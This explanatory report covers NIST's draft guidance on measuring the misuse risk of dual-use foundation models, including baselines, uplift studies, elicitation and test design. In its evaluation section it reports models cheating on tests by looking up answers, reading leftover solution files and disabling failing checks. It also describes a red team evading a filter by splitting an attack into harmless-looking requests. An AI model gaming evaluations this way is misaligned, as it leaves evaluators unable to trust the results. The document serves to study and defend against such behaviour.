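# How NIST's guidance on dual-use foundation models recommends measuring misuse risk

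## What is NIST's misuse-risk guidance, and where does measurement come in?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, is a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that build large general-purpose AI models. It addresses one danger, that people will deliberately use such a model to cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government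 now uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

The guidance is voluntary. Developers can skip a practice that does not suit their situation or use a different one. If they substitute a practice, the institute asks for a similar amount of documentation and a reason to think the substitute works at least as well. The main audience is "initial developers", the companies that first train a model, because they know most about its design and control how it first reaches other people. The guidance also includes one paragraph each on cloud providers, sites that host models for download, app makers, outside evaluators and government agencies.

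### The two drafts

The institute published the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). (The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* starts on 8 August, when the institute requested comments.) More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March.

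NIST's own list of the main changes is in its announcement, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*:

- a new appendix (C) on existing methods for measuring misuse risk
- two long appendices on particular fields, one on chemical and biological risk (D) and one on cyber risk (E)
- more stress on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it
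- changes to make the advice usable, in proportion, by developers who release their models openly
- more advice for companies other than the original developer

The first two items account for most of the added length. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), had 17 pages of main text, plus a glossary and a list of example safeguards. The second draft has 21 pages of main text, and its chemical and biological appendix alone adds another 16. In a footnote to that appendix, the institute says that some section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text.

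As of December 2026, NIST appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the guidance, so the second draft is the latest text. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a separate draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The comment period runs until 22 February.

### What the guidance covers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute is concerned about models being misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It treats the sexual imagery as a harm that is already happening and a model's help with weapons as a potential future harm. Of these harms, only chemical, biological and cyber misuse have their own appendices with detailed advice.

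The guidance does not cover accidents, although in the chemical and biological appendix the institute suggests that developers may also want to assess unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. It also excludes small models for one specialised field, but the institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse those too. The first draft also explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's false statements). The second draft has no such list, but it refers developers to other guidance, such as NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, for risks beyond misuse.

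Three definitions matter for everything that follows.

A *dual-use foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The full definition comes from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which also requires that the model be trained on broad data, apply across a wide range of contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, because the definition is based on what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

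*Misuse risk* is the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Following its earlier framework, NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. The definition includes no formula for combining the two, and NIST accepts estimates in words as well as numbers.

A *threat profile* describes one way misuse could happen. It has four parts: the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how harm would result. Threat profiles define which risks to measure. For example, assessing the risk that a model could help a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers requires facts about gangs and hospitals, as well as about whether the model can write malicious code.

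### From forecast to deployment decision

The guidance has seven objectives: identify potential misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose how this work is done. NIST lists practices for each objective, with recommendations and examples of what to document for each practice.

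NIST lists measurement as the fourth objective, but measurement starts well before that and its results matter well after. For example, suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron (the model and all details about it below are invented) and sell access to it over the internet.

**Forecasting capabilities (Practice 1.1).** Heron does not exist yet, so its developer picks proxy models, which are already deployed and likely to have similar abilities. It gives priority to those that many people have used and studied. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The evidence might suggest that Heron will be better than its predecessors at finding software security flaws, without showing by how much. When a forecast is uncertain, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises the developer to consider testing the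 model more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

**Writing threat profiles (Practice 1.2).** Before training, the developer turns the forecast into a list of threat profiles. One profile for Heron describes a criminal gang that extorts money from hospitals. The developer lists the tasks the gang would have to complete: find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code to exploit it, spread through the network, lock the files, and collect the ransom. It then notes how much Heron might help with each task, which could be a lot for the first two and hardly at all for the last. This is useful because, as the institute points out, harm often depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with.

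The same capability can require several profiles. NIST gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. Heron's developer therefore writes a separate profile for a foreign intelligence service.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute reversed the order of these two steps after the first draft, which put threat profiles first and the capability forecast last of the three practices under this objective. Starting with the forecast probably saves work, since a developer need not describe misuse that its model could not support. But if nobody foresees a capability, it will have no threat profile and so perhaps no test. The institute offers two partial remedies. Developers should have a plan for adding profiles as new risks are discovered, and they can consider letting experts experiment freely with unfinished versions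 of the model.

**Estimating likelihood and impact (Practice 1.3).** For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It considers how many such actors there are, what they want, what they are capable of, and what obstacles they already face. It also considers the tools they already have, so that it assesses only the risk Heron would add. The estimates for the two profiles may differ considerably. An intelligence service can do great damage, but it already has skilled people and may gain little from Heron, while a gang without a good programmer may gain much more.

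These estimates are still guesses about a model that nobody has trained yet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests checking them by comparing past risk assessments with the proxy models' later real-world effects. I expect few developers have much of a record to check yet, but without one, nobody can tell whether their estimates are any good.

The developer should also address the second objective before training, by deciding which safeguards each anticipated capability would require and what to do if later measurements show that those safeguards are not enough.

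**Testing capabilities (Practice 4.1).** The institute recommends testing a model during training, after training and once it is part of a product. Developers can start with quick, simple tests. Heron's developer might ask Heron to spot security flaws in short snippets of code, which is much easier than finding them in real software. If Heron fails, that is some evidence that it cannot do the harder task. If it passes, the developer still knows little about whether it can, and moves on to a slower, more realistic test, such as having Heron try to break into a practice server.

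The developer should also try to get the best performance it can out of the model, through better prompts, extra software or further training, because an attacker might do the same. If Heron does break into the practice server, the developer has evidence to support the gang's threat profile, which was previously only a forecast. The developer then needs to know whether its safeguards would keep the gang from using this ability.

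**Red-teaming safeguards (Practice 4.2).** The developer has trained Heron to refuse requests for help with attacks and has added a filter that blocks suspicious conversations. It then hires a red team to play the attacker and try to reach a defined goal despite these safeguards. Unlike Practice 4.1, which measures what Heron can do, this tests what an outsider can get Heron to do. The institute suggests finding the minimum level of access the red team needs to succeed. For example, the team might get past the filter in two days with only an ordinary customer account, by splitting the attack into requests that each look harmless.

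**Assessing residual risk (Practice 5.2).** The developer improves the filter, asks the red team to try again, and then estimates the residual risk, the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. That risk depends on the planned release as well as on the model. Selling access to the public exposes the model to more potential attackers than offering it to a few known customers. Publishing Heron's weights, the files that contain its parameters, would let anyone run it on their own machines. The institute notes that a developer then has very little power to take the model back or stop others from modifying it.

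**Deciding on deployment (Practice 5.3).** If the remaining risk is too high, the developer considers changing or delaying the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, or release the model to fewer people. The institute also suggests a margin of safety in case the real risk is higher than the measured one. The margin should be larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain. Heron's developer might sell access only to security companies for the first three months and observe how they use it.

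The institute leaves each developer to decide how much misuse risk is acceptable, but the developer has to document why the risks of the release fall within its own tolerance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft was firmer. It called this practice "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and listed cancelling a release as an option alongside changing or delaying it. The second draft has a milder title, "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments", and no longer lists cancellation or advises developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile in advance. Two developers could therefore get identical test results for Heron, make opposite decisions, and both be following the guidance.

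After the release, the developer monitors how people use Heron and records misuse. It then uses those records in the forecast for its next model, for which Heron will be a proxy.

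## What should a model's risk be compared with?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits its guidance to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds. For example, suppose Heron, the invented model from the previous section, explains how a famous computer worm spread. If a search engine finds the same explanation in seconds, Heron has added almost no risk, even though its answer may look alarming in a test report.

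To find the marginal risk, a developer needs a *baseline*, a level of performance or harm to compare the model's effect with. In Practice 1.3, the baseline is the tools that attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools". The developer then considers whether the new model would let them attack more often, on a larger scale, more cheaply or more effectively. The developer also considers how well prepared society is to defend itself.

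### Where the idea comes from

In AI, the concept owes much to a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people could reach opposite conclusions from facts like these unless they stated what they were comparing the models with. They proposed assessing each kind of misuse in six steps:

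1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
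6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Practice 1.3 covers much of the same material, and the first step closely resembles a threat profile. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. As a result, none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk to society, though this did not make the studies wrong.

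They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated search for software security flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use AI to find and fix the flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They found a considerable marginal risk, and real victims, in the case of sexual imagery of real people, altered without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model, once someone has adapted it, lets a person with no editing skill produce pictures of a particular individual. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can recall them.

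The first of those judgements concerned the models of early 2024 and has quickly become dated. Kapoor and colleagues said they were assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An estimate of marginal risk needs a date because the model's abilities and the alternatives to it keep changing.

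### Four baselines in one document

Besides the tools that attackers already have, the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses at least three other baselines in the guidance, each to answer a different question.

| Baseline | Where the institute uses it | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools already available, including other AI models | Practice 1.3 | Would this model give attackers anything new? |
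| People working without the model | Uplift studies, in the chemical and biological appendix | How much better do people perform with the model's help? |
| Human experts | Expert comparisons, in the same appendix | Is the model, or a novice using it, getting close to expert performance? |
| The present level of harm | Cyber appendix | How much would today's losses grow? |

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Suppose Heron's developer asks three groups of 100 novices to break into a practice server. The figures are invented. Ten novices succeed with only a search engine, 28 with a search engine and the best AI model already on the market, and 30 with a search engine and Heron. Of 100 security professionals working without AI, 80 succeed.

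A developer could truthfully publicize any of three comparisons. Heron triples a novice's chance of success compared with people who have no AI, which sounds like a reason to hold it back. It adds only two successes in a hundred compared with the tools already available, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Novices using Heron still do badly compared with experts.

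The present level of harm matters for a different reason, because it determines how much damage a given percentage increase would do. If break-ins of this kind already cost hospitals $1 billion a year, a 2% rise would add $20 million in losses, compared with $20,000 if they cost $1 million. So a model that gives attackers only a little extra help can still lead to a lot of damage if many attackers are already at work.

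The phrase "without the model" can mean without any AI or only without the model being tested. The institute defines an uplift study as a comparison of people with and without model assistance, which leaves open whether the control group may use an older model. In the example, Heron's uplift is 20 percentage points if the control group has no AI and two points if it has the best existing model. Comparisons with experts are also difficult, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI testing need to be more rigorous and transparent.

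The marginal risk also depends on the attacker, as with the criminal gang and the intelligence service in the previous section. In the chemical and biological appendix, the institute lists a model's "counterfactual effect" as one of three factors for deciding which scenarios to examine closely. It says a model helps some groups less because they are already likely to succeed by certain routes, such as making a known pathogen in a professional laboratory.

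Sometimes there is no baseline. The institute gives the example of designing new biological agents, where developers may have no existing performance to compare with and no safe way to run laboratory tests.

### Using another model as the yardstick

Laboratory studies with human volunteers are slow and expensive. NIST suggests a cheaper method, comparing the new model with a proxy model whose risks people already understand better. It considers this method especially valuable for developers with limited resources.

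In the institute's example, model A has already undergone laboratory uplift studies. The developer of model B has no laboratory, so it gives both models written questions about laboratory troubleshooting. If B scores significantly lower than A, the developer might conclude that B "presents a manageable risk".

In the institute's example, the laboratory studies found that A did provide "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis". If A helps enough to be dangerous, showing that B is weaker does not show that B is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of novices complete a procedure without AI and 20% complete it with A, and that the developer regards anything above 5% as dangerous. B could be much weaker than A and still bring the rate to 12%. The argument that B is safe because it is weaker than A works far better if the laboratory studies found that A made little difference, because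 a weaker model should then make little difference too.

Even in that case, the developer has to rely on several assumptions:

- Scores on the written questions track practical help. Model B might know less than A but be better at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.
- The developer got the best performance it could out of both models. If B scored lower because it refused some questions, or because only A had a search tool, the gap reveals little about what an attacker could get from B.
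- The questions are hard enough to separate the models. If both answer nearly everything correctly, a small gap may be noise.
- The studies of A involved people and tasks like those in B's threat profiles. A study with biology graduates may be a poor guide to what someone with no training could do.
- The two releases expose the public to similar danger. If A runs only on its developer's monitored servers while anyone can download B, then B could be the riskier model despite its lower score.

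The U.S. AI Safety Institute addresses part of this elsewhere by recommending that developers compare test results with real-world observations of proxy models, to learn how scores relate to what happens outside the test. Without these observations, developers can consider running more realistic tests. The institute also says that developers need to combine a relative score with other evidence about the proxy's potential for misuse. A developer with few resources may struggle to get that evidence, since much of it belongs to the company that made the proxy.

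For open models, the comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing open models with existing tools and proprietary models, but warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm could follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's safeguards, and users can weaken those safeguards further by training the model themselves.

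### When the baseline moves

Suppose each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The table below uses invented figures for the share of novices who complete a dangerous task.

| Tools available | Success rate | Increase over predecessor | Increase over AI-free rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2% | | |
| First model | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second model | 4.5% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
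| Third model | 6.5% | 2 points | 4.5 points |

A developer could release all three models under a rule that each may add no more than two percentage points to the success rate people can already achieve. Yet with the third model, novices succeed in 65 of every thousand attempts, more than three times the 20 they managed without AI.

The rule also favours frequent releases. A developer that released the third model without the first two would break it, because the success rate would jump by 4.5 points, but one that released all three in turn would not. The rule doesn't limit the total increase either, so ten more models, each adding two points, could take the success rate to 26.5% without breaking the rule.

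A fixed baseline would reveal this, because the second model already exceeds the two-point limit when measured against the AI-free rate. But a fixed baseline can also mislead. Withholding the third model would not bring the success rate back to 2%, because novices could still use the second model, so at most two points of the increase would be prevented. The moving baseline is the right one for working out what a single release changes, while the fixed one is better for working out whether AI as a whole has made the world too dangerous or whether existing defences are still good enough.

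*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem in developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reports that developers do not consistently specify which they use, and warns that under a post-AI baseline each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between fixed historical standards and marginal risk.

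By this classification, Practice 1.3 uses a post-AI baseline, because the institute counts existing models among the tools attackers already have. The institute also recommends updating estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable. This keeps each estimate current, but a developer could follow the recommendation for years without ever adding up the increases in risk from successive models.

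### Should a rival's model count?

The main argument for counting other companies' models is that attackers can switch. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on Heron will inconvenience honest customers and stop few attacks. A second argument is that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) accepts this. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when an AI system replaces an existing process, the true outcomes of both are often unknown, so measuring the difference between them may be more feasible.

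Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind, for instance, may lower its security levels if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft counts open-weight models among the tools people already have.

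In the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, so it may drop the clause.

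Those conditions are sensible but hard to meet. A company would need to know what its rival's model can do and how good that model's safeguards are, and companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

Williams and colleagues also list conditions that must hold for a developer to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without changing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths may be more harmful in combination. The first seems especially doubtful for the least skilled attackers, who may simply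 use the most famous chatbot and who could also benefit most from a model's help.

Meta's framework applies its critical threshold only if an attack would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this condition means that if either of two models would be enough for an attacker, neither crosses the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to an asbestos case in which a worker has been employed at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

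A blog post, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks the whole concept with a comparison to virus research. It argues that a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. That is surely right, but marginal risk, calculated properly, does not excuse the laboratory either. If the two accidents are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so nearly all of its risk is marginal.

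The objection has more force when the danger is already high. One example in the discussion under the post has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a bad outcome. Two of them would make it 96% likely, and all three 99.2% likely. Each can claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 points, although any one of them alone would be intolerable. The same can happen with misuse at much lower levels of danger, because an attacker needs only one model that is good enough. A small marginal risk can mean that a model is harmless or that the alternatives are already dangerous, and a developer should say which is the case.

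Anthropic has moved towards judging its obligations by what the rest of the industry does. It says its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, though the May 2025 version, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, already let it lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July no longer contains the general commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. But every company can make this argument about the others. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless company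 sets the standard for all, and of a slower decline through many small steps.

Even so, Anthropic has kept a fixed baseline for at least one danger. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means, so later models don't change the comparison. Anthropic's regular risk reports also assess overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

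Other developers could do the same at little extra cost, since one study can include both a control group without AI and a control group with the best existing model. For the third model in the table, the developer would then report an increase of two points over its predecessor and 4.5 points over no AI.

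## How should a developer test what a model can do?

While Heron is still being trained, its developer can begin the tests that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends in Practice 4.1. Starting then gives the developer time to prepare safeguards before training ends. Later, the developer needs to test any product that uses Heron as well as the trained model, because tools can add to a model's abilities. On its own, Heron might only explain how to scan a hospital's network for weak points, but inside a security product that runs scanning software, it could carry out the scan.

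### From cheap tests to costly ones

A developer can save a lot of money by starting with cheap tests and running realistic ones only where the results are inconclusive or worrying. Suppose Heron's threat profiles contain 40 tasks, and that a cheap test costs $2,000 per task and a realistic one $500,000 (all figures invented). Testing every task realistically would cost $20 million. If the cheap tests clear 30 tasks, the developer pays $80,000 for all 40 cheap tests and $5 million for realistic tests of the other ten.

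The order also makes sense because a false all-clear, which ends testing of that task, is worse than a false alarm, which costs money. The institute expects some false alarms, since an early benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. To avoid false all-clears, a developer should make its cheap tests easy for the model and continue testing whenever a result is doubtful.

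The institute also recommends consulting experts when designing the tests. A specialist in hospital security might point out that gangs often get in with stolen passwords. A test of whether Heron can find software flaws would miss that route.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers prompted it poorly. Elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, helps testers distinguish between these explanations.

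For example, suppose Heron completes 10 of 100 break-in exercises when it gets only a one-line instruction. Clearer instructions bring this to 18. When the developer also lets Heron run code and read the error messages, it completes 35. Giving it ten times as long on each exercise raises this to 44, and further training on worked examples raises it to 52. With these invented numbers, the first score would understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The institute says that if attackers could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should allow for the difference when interpreting the results.

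Refusals can also lower a score. If Heron declines 30 of the exercises because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, the score partly measures its safeguards, which Practice 4.2 covers separately.

The guidance has little on how to organise elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) has more. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union. It wrote its advice for outside evaluators who run automated tests, but developers can use most of it too. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets:

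- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for getting to know how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators leave untouched until the final test

Evaluators who refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final test may end up with prompts that suit those questions and work less well on others. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and to state whether the model's safeguards were on.

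Dividing a small test makes the final result less precise. If Heron's developer keeps back 24 of its 100 exercises for the final test and Heron completes 12 of those 24, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The International Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

### Contamination and cheating

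A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. This is called contamination, and it happens easily when developers train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. NIST recommends keeping test data out of the training data and measuring any overlap that remains.

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. This is the safer error for a developer trying to rule out danger, because a model that fails even after memorising some of the answers is probably weak. But contamination can falsely reassure a developer who compares its model with a proxy. Suppose Heron and the proxy can both answer 60% of questions they have never seen, but the proxy has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. The proxy will score about 70% and Heron about 60%, so Heron's developer may wrongly conclude that Heron is less dangerous.

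Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping questions or answers private, as the International Network suggests. NIST does this in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which volunteers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps hidden. NIST says the first three tasks are in image analysis, so the programme does not yet help much with measuring misuse risk.

Models can also cheat during the test. The International Network's examples include searching for the answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment, and disabling checks that their code is failing. The Network recommends turning off internet access unless the task requires it, isolating the test environment, and reading transcripts of what the model did. If there are too many transcripts for people to read, another AI model can search them for signs of cheating, as long as people check a sample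 of its judgements.

### Records and real-world checks

The institute asks developers to list the tasks they used for each threat profile, along with the results and a representative sample of the data. They should describe each test in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts, the model's settings and any AI model used for grading. They should explain how the tasks relate to the misuse they are worried about.

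Publishing these records can conflict with keeping the test questions private, since published questions may end up in the next model's training data. Some questions may also be dangerous in themselves. The institute lets developers limit sensitive details to selected parties, such as national security authorities. This protects the test, but outside researchers then cannot repeat it.

Even a reproducible score needs interpretation, and the real-world record of proxy models can help. If criminals have already attacked real hospitals with a proxy that completes 40% of the break-in exercises, Heron's 52% is alarming. If a widely used proxy with the same score has led to no known attacks, Heron's result is less alarming, although this depends on how hard anyone has looked for them.

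### Classifying tests

Appendix C of the guidance describes tests by five characteristics, which a developer can use to work out what a test result is evidence for. The examples below come from the institute, and some are simplified.

| Characteristic | Category | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Questions and answers | A public science benchmark |
| | Questions and answers with tools | Biology questions, with access to analysis software |
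| | Computer environment | Breaking into a practice server |
| | Human interaction | A biosecurity expert poses as an attacker and grades the replies |
| | Physical environment | Advising someone in a laboratory, or steering a drone around obstacles |
| | Simulated environment | Advising someone in a virtual-reality laboratory |
| Grading | Known correct answer | Checking multiple-choice answers against a key |
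| | Marking guide (rubric) | An expert judges whether instructions are precise enough to help an attacker |
| | Effect on the environment | Measuring whether a laboratory procedure worked |
| Model's role | Working alone | Finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it |
| | Helping a person (uplift study) | A novice uses the model to fix problems with a laboratory procedure |
| Conclusion | Absolute | Attacking real-world software |
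| | Relative to another model or to people | Comparing two models on the same hacking exercises |
| Closeness to the harmful task | Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system |
| | Safe proxy | Making a harmless agent with properties similar to a dangerous one |
| | Subtask | One difficult step of a laboratory procedure |
| | Similar capabilities | Ordinary, benign use of the model in biology laboratories |
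| | Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short snippets of code |

A test supports an absolute conclusion when it resembles real misuse closely enough that the developer can judge the danger from the score alone. A test that supports a relative conclusion shows only how one model compares with another or with people, so the developer needs other evidence to judge how dangerous the model is.

It matters whether a model works alone or helps a person, because many tasks do not divide neatly between model and human. For such tasks, the institute says, only testing the model and the person together gives a directly meaningful measure of performance.

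Two hypothetical tests show how the classification works. One is a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology. In the other, novices try to grow a harmless virus in a laboratory, half with Heron's help and half without.

| Characteristic | Multiple-choice benchmark | Laboratory study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment | Questions and answers | Physical, with human interaction |
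| Grading | Known correct answer | Effect on the environment: did the virus grow? |
| Model's role | Working alone | Helping a person |
| Conclusion | Relative | Absolute, and relative to people without the model |
| Closeness to the harmful task | Simpler task or similar capabilities | Safe proxy |

The last row requires the most judgement. A benchmark that tests textbook facts is simpler than the harmful task, so a model that fails it is unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon. Questions about why an experiment went wrong give better evidence because they call for some of the same skills as the harmful task, but the developer can no longer assume that they are much easier than that task.

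The laboratory study is a reliable proxy only if growing the harmless virus takes the same abilities as growing a dangerous one, and it may not. For example, a supplier might sell the harmless virus with clear instructions, while someone growing a dangerous one has to work from incomplete descriptions and avoid attention. In that case, success in the study would overstate the danger. But if all the novices failed even with Heron's help, the result would be reassuring, because the real task would be harder.

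The categories describe a test's design, so a badly run test can fall into the same ones as a good test. A laboratory study with 10 participants would fill the right-hand column the same way as one with 500. The table also leaves out an advantage of the benchmark, which is that the developer can run it in an afternoon on every version of Heron.

### Ruling out danger

Tests that need few resources are much better at showing that a model is not dangerous than at showing that it is. The argument for this has two versions, one based on subtasks and the other on simpler tasks.

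Suppose an attack has five steps and Heron must do all of them. Its chance of completing the attack cannot be higher than its chance of completing the hardest step:

P(whole attack) ≤ the smallest of P(step 1), …, P(step 5)

If Heron completes four of the five steps 90% of the time and the fifth 3% of the time, it can complete at most 3% of attacks. The developer could have learned this by testing only the hardest step.

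Success at individual steps is weak evidence that a model can complete a whole task. If a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it will complete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It might also do every step well separately but lose track of the overall plan.

Even the 3% limit holds only if the developer has elicited the model's best performance and the attacker has no other way of getting the step done. If Heron writes poor malicious code, for example, a gang with a good programmer may simply write its own. The limit also applies to a single attempt. If Heron can freely try the step 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

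The other version of the argument uses a task that is easier than the harmful one but not part of it, such as finding flaws in snippets of code. The developer then doesn't have to reproduce the harmful task, but the argument relies on experts to judge correctly which task is easier for a model.

Developers may not be able to tell which tests will be easier for a model. NIST's *New Report* summarises NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI testing. NIST researchers analysed how 22 language models did on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and models, or that the ratings may be inaccurate even for people. All of these questions were hard, though, and a code snippet and a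 large program differ in difficulty much more than two exam questions do. The finding is a reason to choose screening tests that are easier by a large margin.

### When models pass the easy tests

A test can provide evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails it. The International Network warns evaluators of leading models to watch for *saturated* tests, on which the best models all score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

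To see how this affects screening, suppose Heron's developer thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron can do some dangerous task. The developer gives Heron an easy test that 98% of models with the ability would pass. The table compares an early period, when 40% of models without the ability would pass, with a later one, when 95% would. The figures are invented, and the last two rows are calculated using Bayes' theorem.

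| | Early period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with the dangerous ability that pass | 98% | 98% |
| Models without it that pass | 40% | 95% |
| Chance that Heron has the ability if it fails | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Chance that Heron has the ability if it passes | 38% | 20.5% |

In the early period, a fail tells the developer almost conclusively whether Heron is dangerous. In the later period, Heron will almost certainly pass whether or not it is dangerous, so a pass barely changes the developer's estimate of 20%.

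Making a test harder helps only up to a point. To rule out danger, a test has to be hard enough for the model to fail and easy enough that any dangerous model would pass. As the model's ability approaches the dangerous level, fewer tests meet both requirements, and eventually none do. The savings also disappear if the model passes. If Heron passes all 40 cheap tests, its developer has spent $80,000 and still has to pay $20 million for the realistic ones.

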